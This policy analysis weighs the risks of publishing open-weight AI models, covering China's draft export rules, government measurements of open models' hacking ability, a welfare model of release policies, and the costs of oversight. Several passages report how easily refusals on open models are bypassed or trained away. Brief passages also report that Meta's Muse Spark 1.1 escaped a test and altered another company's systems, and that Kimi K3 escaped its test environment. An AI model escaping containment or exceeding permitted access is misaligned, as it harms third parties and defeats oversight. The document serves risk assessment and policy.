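The hardware needed to run a model restrains some users too. Aspen Digital's *Beyond Model Restrictions* describes Kimi K3 as the largest open-weight model from China at its release. Webster writes that the most capable open models can need millions of dollars' worth of hardware to run at full capacity, but that is the cost of serving many people quickly, and an attacker working alone needs less. A model with 2 trillion weights fills about 1 terabyte at half a byte per weight, so 13 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory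 each could just hold it. Sixteen such chips, rented at an assumed $3 an hour each, would cost $48 an hour.

Few opportunistic misusers will assemble such a machine, but they can pay a company to run the model for them. The cost of hardware mainly limits who can use the largest models in private. It pushes everyone else towards hosting companies, which can monitor for abuse if they choose to.

### China's rules on release

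Most of the leading open-weight models are Chinese, so the Chinese government's decisions affect their supply more than the US government's do. Webster is certain that the Chinese government could stop companies from releasing weights, and infers that it did not see DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 as an unacceptable risk. Open releases have brought Chinese companies attention, investment and customers. In a July 2026 speech, President Xi Jinping called for both openness and AI that is secure and controllable. Webster interprets this as a sign that the government has not yet decided how to balance the two. He doubts that fear of dissidents would lead to a clampdown, because China's internet is already closely monitored, and thinks cyberattacks on Chinese interests are a more likely cause.

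In July 2026 Reuters reported that Chinese authorities had talked to companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about possibly limiting foreign access to the country's most advanced models (AsiaOne). On 16 October, China's commerce and science ministries formally proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them related to AI, to the catalogue of those that companies may not export, or may export only with a licence (商务部, 2026, Announcement No. 48). The public could comment until 15 November.

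Token Runner's *Beijing's Turn* (2026) reports that, under the annex, a model would need an export licence if it was trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, had at least 2 trillion parameters (roughly, weights), or ranked among the world's top ten on mainstream public tests at the time of export. The draft would ban the export of models trained on what China classes as "core data" and then offered as a service. According to the ministry's spokesperson, it would also ban technology for generating malicious code with AI and restrict AI-assisted discovery of software flaws.

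| Way of reaching foreign users | Treatment of a restricted model under the draft |
|---|---|
| Access through an app, website or programming interface | Outside the controls on exporting models |
| Installation on a foreign customer's machines | Licence needed |
| Installation on the developer's own cloud abroad | Automatic licence possible |
| New publication of the weights | Automatic licence |
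| Weights already public | Outside the controls |

The automatic licence is meant to let a company export almost as soon as it files, so on paper the draft hardly restricts open release. It would give Beijing notice of each release and a legal procedure that officials could later make stricter. Part of this already applies, since companies have had to register since 16 October before they transfer or license a listed technology abroad, stating the recipient, destination, intended use and expected value. MiniMax told the Hong Kong stock exchange on 23 October that it had registered the open release of some of its models. Yuyuan Tantian, an account affiliated with Chinese state media, reported that DeepSeek had also registered and gone ahead with its release.

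The ministry's draft is almost the opposite of American practice. The Diffusion Rule exempted published weights, and the order of June 2026 cut off foreigners who used Anthropic's models through the company's servers. China would require a licence to transfer weights but would not restrict hosted access. The Chinese approach is more sensible for preventing misuse, because a provider can monitor and suspend hosted users. But the draft also covers chip design and solar panels, and protecting Chinese industry is plainly one of its aims.

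### How far open models trail closed ones

The delay before an open-weight model matches the best closed models is the time defenders have to prepare. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by Britain's AISI in July 2026, gives the institute's first estimate of this delay for hacking. It puts the delay at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for the open models AISI had tested from the first nine months of 2025.

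The institute gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, which ranged from those a data analyst could manage to those requiring more than ten years' experience in security. The testers then looked for the earlier closed model with a similar success rate and counted the months between the two releases. GLM-5.2 matched Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released four months earlier, at every level of difficulty.

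AISI also tested the models on a simulated company network of about 20 machines, where a complete attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than a closed model released seven months earlier, which was not at the frontier even then. AISI gives the network results less weight because it has fewer such tests.

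| Open-weight model | Closed model with similar results on short tasks | Lag | Cost per task that both always solved (open / closed) | Cost of one full network attempt (open / closed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.6 | 4 months | $6.12 / $15.17 | $46 / $85 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Opus 4.5 | 5 months | $0.28 / $12.50 | $1.19 / $85 |

At the developers' advertised prices, an attacker could make about 70 attempts with V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus. Real costs may differ, because AISI ran the open models through other providers. The extra attempts help if the model fails by chance, but hardly at all if it always gets stuck at the same step.

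The estimate has other limits. It rests on two models and covers only hacking. The simulated networks had no active defenders. AISI did not tune the open models for the tests, so it probably slightly underestimated them. When progress comes in jumps, a lag in months is also a poor measure of the gap in ability. The comparison used closed models from February 2026 and earlier, so it left out the April gains from Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which were among the largest AISI had seen.

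Kimi K3 gave a first indication of how open models would compare after that jump. AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested it in July, and CAISI (2026) published the results on the 23rd. K3 completed an average of 17 of the network attack's 32 steps, against 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable American models. It finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts, but with so few attempts, its true success rate could be anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. In a separate test on 41 known flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser, K3 never gained full control of the target, while the leading models did so on an average of 20 flaws. CAISI concludes that K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself once somebody has given it a way in.

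Estimates for other abilities are similar but rougher. AISI earlier used outside data to put the general gap at four to eight months. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, by Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, puts the performance lag at about 15%.

None of this measures the effect of restricting publication, because hardly any government has tried it. The lag comes from differences in money, chips and know-how, and perhaps from how quickly developers can distil a rival's model. An essay in Lawfare argues that denying models to rivals does not keep the United States ahead. GLM-5.2 appeared within days of the June order against Anthropic, but Z.ai must have trained it well before then, so the timing shows that a substitute existed but does not show that the order produced one.

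### Safeguards on published weights

In AISI's tests, the safeguards on open models did little to hinder the testers, who had not altered the models. When V4-Pro sometimes refused a task, the testers simply asked again. K3's safeguards did not prevent it from attempting attacks. A person who holds the weights can also train the refusals away, which MacCarthy reports can take only minutes for some models.

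Filtering dangerous material out of a model's training data works better than adding safeguards after training. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on data filtered to remove material useful for biological weapons. The filtered models resisted attempts to teach them the missing knowledge through 10,000 training steps on 300 million tokens (word fragments) of relevant text, more than ten times as long as models with safeguards added after training. Filtering caused no measurable loss of ability in other subjects and added less than 1% to the computing needed.

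These models were hundreds of times smaller than Kimi K3, and an agent with a search tool can find much of the information that was filtered out. Filtering looks much more promising for biology than for cyberattacks, because the knowledge needed to attack software is largely the knowledge needed to write it securely. A developer that filtered out this knowledge would have a worse programming model to sell.

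OpenAI's 2025 tests of gpt-oss assumed instead that the safeguards would fail. Its researchers retrained the model for harm, giving it a web browser for biology problems and coding tools for hacking contests. The retrained model performed worse than o3. Few attackers could match OpenAI's staff and computers, so these results were probably close to the worst that anyone could have done with the model that August.

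However, the result reflected the training methods and the tools that people could attach to models at the time. Both have improved since, and the weights of gpt-oss will still be available when they improve again. A cautious developer would want its altered model to fall far enough below the danger threshold to allow for the progress it expects while people are still using the model.

### Documented misuse

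The clearest large-scale harm from downloadable models so far comes from image generators, which are not frontier models. In 2023 Britain's Internet Watch Foundation found more than 20,000 AI-generated images posted in one month on a single dark-web forum for child abuse material, and judged nearly 3,000 of them criminal. The offenders favoured open-source generators they could run on their own computers, and later changes to the official versions could not affect those copies.

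For language models, LameHug and the automated campaign that Google described in November 2026 show that attackers use open weights, though the campaign also used hosted frontier models. The evidence on biological risks is weaker. Andrew Yoon of the non-profit CivAI asked a Chinese open-weight model with its safeguards removed how to make poliovirus, and it answered. This shows that the model no longer refused such requests, but not that the answer was correct or that a novice could have carried it out.

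### Should open-weight models face review before release?

MacCarthy wants the American testing framework to cover open-weight models, which it apparently leaves out, but he opposes banning them as a class. He argues that open-weight models, like closed ones, pose foreseeable risks in ordinary use, and that publishing the weights is a separate business choice that should not excuse a developer from reducing those risks.

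His best example is Meta. During a security test, its closed model Muse Spark 1.1 got onto the internet because of an outside tester's mistake and altered another company's systems. Meta planned to publish the weights of the next version, 1.2. That would let more people run the model with less supervision, so it would be odd to exempt it from review for that reason. According to researchers MacCarthy cites, Kimi K3 also escaped its test environment but did not break into anyone else's systems.

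The usual objection to such a review is that officials would test the model as its developer made it, while the people they worry about would use a version with the safeguards removed. A pass would be little evidence that this version is safe, and might reassure the public without good reason.

MacCarthy replies that people can also strip the safeguards from closed models, by distilling them or by using the retraining services that some providers sell. This is not very convincing, because distillation produces a new and usually weaker model, and a provider that sells retraining can inspect what its customers do with it. His stronger argument is that the possibility of removing a safeguard is no reason to leave it out. Most people will run the model largely unmodified, and a review of the original can catch accidents like the Muse Spark one.

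OpenAI's approach to gpt-oss offers a better answer for deliberate misuse. Reviewers can alter the model themselves, as an attacker would, and judge the result. The objection then applies only to alterations that nobody has thought of yet. Such a test needs the weights, substantial computing power and skilled staff, so a few days of review through an ordinary user account would not be enough. It would also be a heavy burden for a small developer, which is a reason to reserve it for models near the frontier.

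A review could fit between a model's hosted launch and the release of its weights. Moonshot opened the hosted version of Kimi K3 on 16 July and promised the weights by the 27th, and the British and American institutes published their findings in between. The institutes had only hosted access and ran a limited set of tests, and nothing suggests that Moonshot would have withheld the weights if the results had been worse. But a gap like this puts little burden on the developer. If it lasted two or three months, reviewers could do the deeper test, and the developer would see how people misused the model while it could still decide not to release the weights.

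Yuyuan Tantian argues for doing much of the checking after release instead, because testing a model costs far less than training one, and public weights let researchers and governments everywhere look for faults that the developer missed. Outside testers can find such faults, and defenders benefit when they do, but no one can recall the model once its weights are public.

MacCarthy accepts that a review also needs consequences and would ban models that fail, which again raises the problem of enforcement abroad. If only American developers had to pass, many users could switch to Chinese models, and Just Security warns that shutting down American open-weight development would push the world towards Chinese models without slowing China. MacCarthy would instead require every model offered on the American market to pass, whether open or closed, foreign or domestic, and use that requirement as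 leverage in talks with Beijing. The two governments set up a dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents in September, so they at least have a forum for discussing the issue.

The leverage may be modest, because a company that gives its weights away has less to lose from a closed market than one that charges for all use of its model. Moonshot and its rivals do, however, want American customers for their hosted services. China's own draft may be an easier place to start. Its registration form already gives Beijing notice before a release. The form covers who will receive the technology and for what purpose, but the announcement does not mention any test of what the model can do.

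## Whom a withheld release delays: a model with numbers

The decision to publish or withhold a new AI model depends both on what testing shows the model can do and on what people could do without it. Kapoor and colleagues base their method for judging open-weight releases on that comparison.

### Marginal risk in six steps

The analyst first names the threat, including who would misuse the model, how, and with what resources. The analyst next describes the risk that exists without open-weight models and the defences already in place, and only then asks what risk open models add. Finally, the analyst considers how easily defenders could adapt and states the assumptions behind the answer. For example, a model that writes persuasive phishing emails adds little risk if existing filters catch such emails whether a person or a machine wrote them.

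In 2024 Kapoor and colleagues used the method and found low marginal risk from automated flaw-finding, a rating now out of date, but considerable marginal risk from sexual images of real people made without consent. Users could retrain open image generators on a particular person, run them on a laptop and easily get round built-in limits. An official therefore can't assign one level of risk to open weights in general.

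Six of the seven earlier misuse studies that Kapoor and colleagues examined were incomplete by this standard. Their conclusions might still have been right, but the studies alone could not show that open models had added risk. Tse and colleagues report that most evaluations still do not compare a model systematically with existing tools. Wallace and colleagues did make this comparison in OpenAI's study of gpt-oss. They retrained gpt-oss for harm but tested the rival open models, including DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K2, as released. This made the comparison cautious, because it probably overstated the risk that gpt-oss added.

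#### The choice of baseline

The answer also depends on what the analyst compares the release with. Ziosi and colleagues found that different developers use human performance, an earlier state of the world, their own previous model or a competitor's model as the baseline. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* recommends that developers state which kind of baseline they use, because releases that each seem safe compared with the latest models can add up to an unacceptable risk.

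Competitors' models are the most contested baseline. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found that at least six companies' safety frameworks referred to this baseline. Anthropic's and OpenAI's frameworks allowed weaker safeguards if a rival passed the same danger threshold without comparable safeguards. The companies reasoned that strict safeguards on one model achieve little when an equally capable model lacks them.

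That is sometimes true, but a company can rarely verify how capable a rival's model is or how well its safeguards work. Some harms, such as bad medical advice, also grow with the number of users, so a second careless company makes them worse. Williams and colleagues doubt that an airline could persuade a regulator to relax its safety rules because a competitor had killed more people. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) adds that if companies also count the models they expect from rivals, each may behave recklessly because it expects the others to.

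Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not weigh risks against benefits or account for unforeseen dangers. The method also leaves open how to treat a substitute that some people can get and others can't. A state agency might replace a withheld model within months while a volunteer software maintainer waits years. Commey's economic model makes the comparison separately for each group.

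### Three groups and four release policies

Commey starts with a laboratory that has finished a model useful for both attack and defence. The laboratory's decision about releasing it affects three groups: sophisticated adversaries, opportunistic misusers and scattered defenders, such as software maintainers.

The laboratory can choose between four policies:

- controlled access, in which the model stays hosted or limited to approved users
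- defender-first release, in which selected defenders get the model for a period τ before the weights become public
- safeguarded open release, with the weights published at once along with default safeguards
- minimally restricted open release, with the weights published at once and few safeguards

Under controlled access, adversaries and defenders each wait a random time for an adequate substitute. Commey assumes that the chance of finding one in any week stays the same however long they have waited. Each group therefore has its own constant rate, λ, and an average wait of 1/λ. The baseline rates are 0.95 a year for adversaries and 0.70 for defenders, which give average waits of 1.05 and 1.43 years. If an adversary has several independent routes to a substitute, such as theft, distillation and a foreign release, their rates add up to λ.

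Harm depends on the gap between what adversaries and defenders can do, and it rises faster than the gap itself. Opportunistic misuse adds further harm. Against this, each policy brings a flow of other benefits, including privacy, competition and local control. Publishing weights also carries a one-time loss because nobody can recall them. The welfare of a policy is

W = ∫ e^(−ρt) [b(t) − H(t)] dt − I,

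where b is the flow of benefits, H the harm, I the one-time loss, and the integral runs from the release onwards. The discount rate ρ is 0.35 a year, so an effect one year away counts about 70% as much as one today, and an effect two years away about half as much.

All the baseline values are illustrative assumptions. They show how the argument works but do not estimate the effect of any real release.

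### How long each side has the capability

Someone who finds a substitute at time T has the capability from then on, which is worth e^(−ρT)/ρ in discounted years. Averaged over all possible waits, this gives

A = λ / (ρ(λ + ρ)).

At the baseline, sophisticated adversaries get 2.09 discounted years with the capability under controlled access and defenders get 1.90, a difference of about 0.18. Because A always rises with λ, restriction gives these adversaries more time than defenders if and only if the adversaries find substitutes faster.

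Restriction still delays the adversaries. With immediate access, each group would have 1/ρ, or 2.86, discounted years of access. Controlled access takes 0.77 discounted years from adversaries and 0.95 from defenders. This does more harm than good if the defenders would have prevented more damage in the time they lost than the adversaries would have done in theirs.

Commey also considers how much capability release adds by a particular date. If the model is worth q to a group, release adds q·e^(−λt), which is q multiplied by the chance that the group would still have no substitute at time t. In the baseline, the model is worth slightly more to adversaries (q = 1.10) than to defenders (q = 0.95). At one year, release adds 0.43 for adversaries and 0.47 for defenders. Before about seven months, it adds more for adversaries, because the model is worth more to them and neither group has had much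 time to find a substitute.

Opportunistic misusers have almost no other way to get what the model offers, so they gain nearly its full benefit whenever it is released. Restriction works best against this group, even if it hardly affects a state agency.

### The threshold at which release overtakes restriction

For a simpler version in which harm rises in direct proportion to the gap, Commey derives an exact threshold. As adversaries find substitutes faster, controlled access prevents less harm, and release looks better by comparison. Release overtakes control when the adversaries' rate exceeds

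λ* = ρθ / (1 − θ).

θ is how much worse release would be than control if adversaries could never get a substitute, divided by the total harm they would do if they had the capability from the start. If θ is 0.5, release is better than control when adversaries' average wait for a substitute is shorter than 2.9 years. At 0.75 the wait would have to be under about 11 months, and at 0.9 under four months.

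There may be no such threshold. If opportunistic misuse or the irreversible loss is large enough, θ is 1 or more, and control is better no matter how quickly adversaries find substitutes. If release brings very large benefits, θ is zero or negative, and release is better even if adversaries could never get the model any other way.

### The chance of a useful head start

A defender-first period gives defenders a head start only if they have protection running before adversaries find a substitute and before the weights become public. If defenders deploy at rate μ and adversaries find substitutes at rate λ, the probability is

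μ/(μ + λ) · (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ)).

The first factor is the chance that defenders win a race with no time limit, and the second accounts for the possibility that the period ends before either side finishes. At the baseline, μ is 2.5 a year, so defenders take 4.8 months on average, and a one-year period succeeds with probability 0.70. If defenders take two years on average (μ = 0.5) and adversaries take three months (λ = 4), the probability is 0.11, and even an unlimited period would raise it only to one in nine (0.111).

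A deployment time of 4.8 months looks optimistic for volunteers, because by November maintainers had patched about one in eight of the flaws reported to them under Project Glasswing. Adversaries may also be faster than the baseline assumes. The four-to-seven-month lag that AISI measured for hacking is the gap between release dates, not any particular group's wait. If adversaries waited that long on average, the one-year probability would fall to between 0.45 and 0.58.

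*The Oracle's Gambit* reaches a more confident conclusion in favor of defender-first release. It models a race over software flaws in which defenders must find a flaw, write a patch, test it and wait for users to install it, while attackers need only a working exploit. If both sides move from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview together, the frequency of attacks rises from 0.27 to 0.34 and defenders are hardly better off. If attackers stay one model behind, the frequency falls to 0.26. Giving defenders the new model first was the best policy in 80 to 95% of random draws, depending on which model replaced which. The calculated head start for Mythos Preview was 24 weeks.

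In that model, attackers cannot steal the new AI model or find a substitute during the head start, so it excludes the problem Commey studies. The success rates also came from one AI model, GPT-5.1, playing five security experts. The result supports defender-first release when the laboratory can keep the AI model away from attackers for several months, but not when attackers have other ways to get it.

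### The baseline ranking

Commey compares the four policies using the version in which harm rises faster than the gap. The components below follow from the published formulas and baseline values.

| Policy | Other benefits | Harm | One-time loss and cost of delay | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defender-first release after 1.72 years | 0.75 | 1.44 | 0.38 | −1.07 |
| Safeguarded open release | 0.97 | 1.70 | 0.38 | −1.11 |
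| Controlled access | 0.23 | 1.69 | 0 | −1.46 |
| Minimally restricted open release | 1.14 | 2.58 | 0.52 | −1.96 |

Defender-first release comes out best, but its lead over safeguarded open release is less than 0.05. The 1.72-year period is close to the two-year limit that Commey imposed and is not a recommendation. Lengthening the period from one year to 1.72 raises the chance of a head start only from 0.70 to 0.72. Most of the gain from the extra months comes from postponing opportunistic misuse and the loss from irreversible publication.

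Safeguarded open release and controlled access cause almost the same harm. Release puts the model in more defenders' hands, which roughly cancels out the extra misuse and the adversaries' earlier access. It then adds an irreversible loss of 0.38 but gains 0.74 in other benefits, enough to put it ahead. If every policy brought only the benefits of controlled access, controlled access would rank first. The baseline therefore shows that publishing weights can be worthwhile if privacy, competition and local control are worth enough, not that it makes the world safer than restricting them.

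Default safeguards also help, even though Commey assumes that sophisticated adversaries can remove them. At the baseline, they deter 62% of opportunistic misuse, a benefit worth 1.10 over time. They also hinder legitimate work and reduce other benefits, which together offset about 0.39 of that gain.

#### How much the assumptions matter

Commey then varied thirteen inputs over 2,048 combinations. Safeguarded open release was best in 43.6% of them, defender-first release in 31.3%, controlled access in 18.3% and minimally restricted release in 6.8%. These percentages are not probabilities that a policy is right, because nobody knows how often each combination occurs.

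With narrower ranges for the inputs, controlled access was best in 7.7% of combinations. With wider ranges it was best in 32.3%, almost level with safeguarded open release at 33.4%. The wider ranges include cases where release brings no extra benefits and safeguards deter as little as 10% of opportunistic misuse. An analyst who considers such cases realistic will find much more support for restriction.

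Some inputs matter more than others. The next table compares the lowest and highest quarter of each input's range.

| Input | Share won by controlled access, lowest quarter | Highest quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Opportunistic misuse | 2.5% | 38.2% |
| Extra benefits of release | 31.5% | 6.5% |
| Possible one-time loss under controlled access | 25.8% | 12.7% |
| Speed at which adversaries find substitutes | 25.3% | 12.9% |

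The speed of sophisticated adversaries, the usual subject of the debate, has a moderate effect on the result, while the amount of opportunistic misuse has a much larger one. Evidence that China could soon match a withheld model is therefore relevant to a release decision but does not settle it.

### Which quantity each instrument changes

The table is an interpretation, because Commey does not assess the four policy instruments. It matches each instrument to the quantity that instrument would most directly change, then applies Commey's formulas with the other inputs at their baseline values.

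| Instrument | Quantity | Example | Change in welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-release evaluation | Share of opportunistic misuse that safeguards deter, if testers' findings lead to repairs | From 62% to 72% | +0.18 for safeguarded open release; +0.10 for defender-first release |
| Laboratory security | The part of the adversaries' rate that comes from theft | From 0.25 to 0 | +0.10 for controlled access; +0.04 for defender-first release |
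| Incident reporting | Speed at which selected defenders deploy protection | From 2.5 to 5 a year | +0.09 for defender-first release |
| Distribution control | The release policy itself | From safeguarded open release to controlled access | −0.35 |

The model shows that an instrument's value depends on the release policy. It does not rank the instruments, because the sizes of these changes are arbitrary and the model leaves out what each would cost.

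Laboratory security is the clearest case. Suppose theft accounts for 0.25 of the adversaries' rate of 0.95 a year. Stopping it lowers the rate to 0.70 and lengthens their average wait from 1.05 to 1.43 years. That happens to equal the defenders' wait, so the adversaries' advantage disappears. Security has this effect only while the weights stay unpublished. The baseline also leaves out other losses from theft, such as the loss of training methods.

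The gain would probably be smaller in practice. In Commey's account of how adversaries choose their effort, closing one route makes the others more worthwhile, so the total rate falls by less than 0.25. Even the size of the theft component is a guess, because little is publicly known about thefts.

The table leaves out a second use of evaluation, which is to measure the model's usefulness for attack and defence before anyone chooses a policy. The formulas treat those values as known. Testing can also improve the safeguards on hosted models. This has almost no value in the baseline, where controlled access already prevents 96% of the opportunistic misuse that minimally restricted release would allow. That assumption is optimistic for a widely sold hosted model, given that British testers found a universal jailbreak in every system they examined.

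Incident reporting could help defenders fix a flaw faster by showing them which one an attacker used. It would help little if they already know about the flaw but lack the staff to fix it.

Distribution control can change several quantities at once. Limits on resellers slow distillation, which lengthens the adversaries' wait. The American order of June 2026 also cut off foreign defenders, which reduces the number of defenders with access. A restriction aimed at adversaries could therefore do better than the table suggests, while one that shuts out allies could do worse.

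### What remains unmeasured

Nobody has measured the waiting times on which the argument rests. Commey lists six unknowns:

- how long sophisticated adversaries need to find an adequate substitute
- how long different kinds of defenders need, and at what cost
- how long it takes to turn access into working protection
- how many attackers only an easy public release would enable, and how much harm they would do
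- how much extra protection comes from having more defenders, and whether a capability is cheaper to use for attack or defence
- how often providers' safeguards block legitimate defensive work, and how quickly a defender can get an exception

Some of these would be fairly easy to measure. Providers could record how often they refuse verified incident responders, and laboratories could record when each partner in a defender-first programme installed a fix. The adversaries' waiting time is much harder to measure, because states hide what they have stolen or built.

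The model also leaves out an AI system that acts against its instructions, so it doesn't count the benefits of containment or of reporting escapes. It treats a substitute as either adequate or not, although a weaker model may be good enough for some attacks. It also assumes that the two groups find substitutes independently, although one foreign open-weight release can reach both on the same day. Such shared events reduce the time in which adversaries have the capability and defenders don't, which is the most harmful situation. Ignoring them probably makes restriction look somewhat worse than it should.

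Publishing a model's weights does not necessarily let defenders and adversaries start using them at the same time. Moonshot recommends at least 64 accelerator chips for running Kimi K3, more than most small defenders can afford. When Commey added delays between publication and use, immediate safeguarded release beat defender-first release only if defenders could start using the weights sooner than adversaries.

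A laboratory may also rank the policies differently than society would. Because it earns subscription income from controlled access, it might restrict a model that defenders need. A company that wants its model to become an industry standard may publish too readily, because most of the harm from misuse falls on others.

### When restriction comes out ahead

The case for restriction is strongest when substitutes are slow to appear. With everything else at the baseline, controlled access beats safeguarded open release if adversaries need more than about three years on average to get a substitute, and it also beats defender-first release if they need more than about 6.7 years. Three years is much longer than the current lag for hacking, but it might be realistic for a model with a rare ability that depends on secret data or methods.

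Controlled access would also beat safeguarded open release if default safeguards deterred less than about 42% of opportunistic misuse, and it would be the best of the four policies if they deterred less than about 18%. The evidence on open-weight models makes deterrence rates this low plausible for cyberattacks, but less plausible for biology if developers filter the training data.

Restriction can also be the better choice when release would help adversaries more than defenders. In one of Commey's examples, defenders find substitutes at a rate of 1.5 a year and adversaries at 0.2, so after one year release adds 3.7 times as much capability to adversaries as to defenders. In another, adversaries find substitutes faster, but release still adds more to their capability because the model is five times as useful to them as to defenders.

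If a state adversary already has an adequate substitute, restriction can't take that capability away, so a government that cites the adversary to defend a restriction is giving the wrong reason. The restriction can still be justified by the misuse and irreversible loss it prevents. At the baseline loss of 0.38, release is better only if its yearly gains, from stronger defence and other benefits, exceed the added misuse by more than 0.13.

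## What each instrument costs and what public money buys

Commey's model leaves out what the instruments cost. A fair comparison has to count government budgets, what companies spend and what users lose. Government budgets are the easiest of these to find, but they can be the smallest. For example, the export order of June 2026 took one letter to issue, but Anthropic's customers went about two and a half weeks without Fable.

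### Public budgets for testing

CAISSI, the American testing centre formerly called CAISI, gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). The think tank IFP puts the centre's total for fiscal 2026 at about $15 million, including a loan from a federal technology fund. Congress has yet to settle the budget for fiscal 2027, the fiscal year starting in October 2026. Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills* notes that temporary funding runs out on 11 December 2026.

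The administration has asked for $28 million for the centre in fiscal 2027, up from $11 million (Gates and Szakal, 2026, *NIST Budget Update*). IFP puts the request at $27 million. The administration also wants to cut the overall budget of NIST, the centre's parent agency, by 28%, not counting projects that members of Congress add.

The centre has support in both the White House and Congress for a bigger budget. In January, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios told a House hearing that the centre "can certainly benefit from more resources" (FedScoop, 2026). In June, the House Science Committee advanced a bill that would establish the centre in law and authorise funding for it (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026). A separate discussion draft would authorise $100 million a year from fiscal 2027 to 2029 (Tech Jack Solutions). An authorisation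 only permits spending, so Congress would still have to provide the money in another bill.

IFP estimates that the centre would need $26 million a year for basic tests and standards, or $84 million for all its tasks under the administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025. The larger budget includes $24.6 million for developing tests and standards and $13.7 million for running tests and following the field. Most of it would pay for staff, at about $350,000 a year for each technical employee, including overheads. IFP's formula implies less than $6 million for computing. IFP wants the government to spend more, so its estimates may be high, but it checked its staffing against comparable institutes, and its larger budget is close to what Britain already spends.

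AISI, Britain's institute, stated in mid-2026 that it had £66 million per financial year and more than 100 technical staff. In October the government announced another £120 million for it, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026). IFP calculates that the United States would need to spend $850 million a year to match Britain's earlier budget as a share of government spending. That comparison exaggerates the gap, because a test costs about the same in a large country as in a small one.

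The European Union has the strongest legal powers but a small team to use them. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when the Commission's enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026 (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Eight think tanks have asked for 160 by 2030 (AI Founders, 2026, *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků*). Until the team grows, AI Founders expects it to act mainly on complaints instead of checking companies systematically. In October, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) described criticism within Europe that the Commission was enforcing the Act too slowly and had committed too few resources.

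### The price of one evaluation

Adding up the labour, computing and other expenses of an evaluation gives a better estimate of its cost than dividing an institute's budget by the number of models it tests, because much of that budget pays for tests that staff can reuse for years. METR's work inside Anthropic occupied the equivalent of two and a half people for 11 weeks. At IFP's rate of $350,000 a year, that is just under $190,000 of labour. Running the models is often cheaper. One full attempt at AISI's simulated company network cost about $85 with Claude Opus, so a thousand attempts would cost about $85,000. A trial with human novices costs much more, because researchers need participants, laboratory space and months of supervision.

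Building a new test is slow. Scale AI and the American centre announced their partnership in February 2025, and their test, DualChem, appeared 20 months later. They worked under a cooperative research agreement, which lets a federal laboratory contribute staff and equipment but not money, so the government did not pay Scale for the test. Scale got a public demonstration of a product it hopes to supply again, and its head of policy told FedScoop that the company could do the same in any field the government chose.

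Delaying a release may cost a developer more than testing the model. Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about $185 million a day. If a new model raised that by 5%, a 30-day delay would cost the company roughly $280 million, more than three times IFP's budget for a fully equipped centre. The 5% is an assumption, and society would lose less than Anthropic, because many customers would keep using an older model or buy from a rival. Developers can also avoid most of the delay by giving the government access during their own final tests. Still, if a few more testers could shorten a review by a week, the time saved might easily be worth their salaries.

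### The cost of security

Better security requires a laboratory to spend money on equipment, guards and engineers, and it also slows research, which may cost more. As a hypothetical example, suppose a laboratory spends $10 billion a year on research. A security staff of 300 at $500,000 each would cost $150 million a year. If isolated networks and extra approvals slowed research by 5%, the laboratory would lose work worth $500 million. A grant for equipment might therefore not persuade a developer to adopt the upper security levels. Any price for SL5 is provisional because its requirements are still a first draft.

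RAND's 2024 report assumed that attackers could spend up to $1 million on an operation at SL3, $10 million at SL4 and $1 billion at SL5. Developing a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so a state that could spend $1 billion on stealing one could also afford to train its own, if it had the chips and the know-how. Protection at SL5 is therefore worth most against states that have the money but lack the chips or the know-how.

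Public help with security depends on agencies having enough staff. In April 2026 the administration proposed cutting $707 million from CISA, which already had nearly 1,000 fewer staff than in January 2025, according to MeriTalk. CISA has a part in the classified cyber test, Gold Eagle and federal incident reporting, so a cut would weaken several instruments. Britain, by contrast, is adding money. Its October package includes £60 million for cyber defences that use AI agents and £70 million for a centre that will look for flaws across critical infrastructure. Most of this money protects possible victims of an attack and does little to secure the laboratories.

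### The cost of reporting

The best official guide to the cost of incident reporting comes from cybersecurity. In April 2024 CISA estimated that its proposed reporting rule for critical infrastructure would cost $2.6 billion over 11 years, $1.4 billion of it for industry and $1.2 billion for the federal government. The agency expected the rule to cover about 316,000 organisations and produce about 210,000 reports. The cost to industry would be roughly $6,700 per report, although much of that would be spent on reading the rule and preserving data rather than writing reports.

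Only a handful of companies develop frontier AI. If together they filed 1,000 reports a year at the same average cost, they would spend less than $7 million. Each report could cost more, since an AI agent's escape is harder to reconstruct than the theft of a password, but reporting would still be cheap for companies of this size. California also reserves its heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

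Finding incidents costs more than reporting them. When Anthropic searched its old records for break-ins, Claude examined 9.2 million transcripts. That would cost $920,000 at an assumed ten cents per transcript, or $9.2 million at a dollar, excluding staff time. A state office also needs people who understand the reports. At IFP's rate of $350,000 per analyst, a staff of twenty would cost $7 million a year. California's maximum fine of $1 million per violation would cover fewer than three analysts for a year.

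### The cost of restriction

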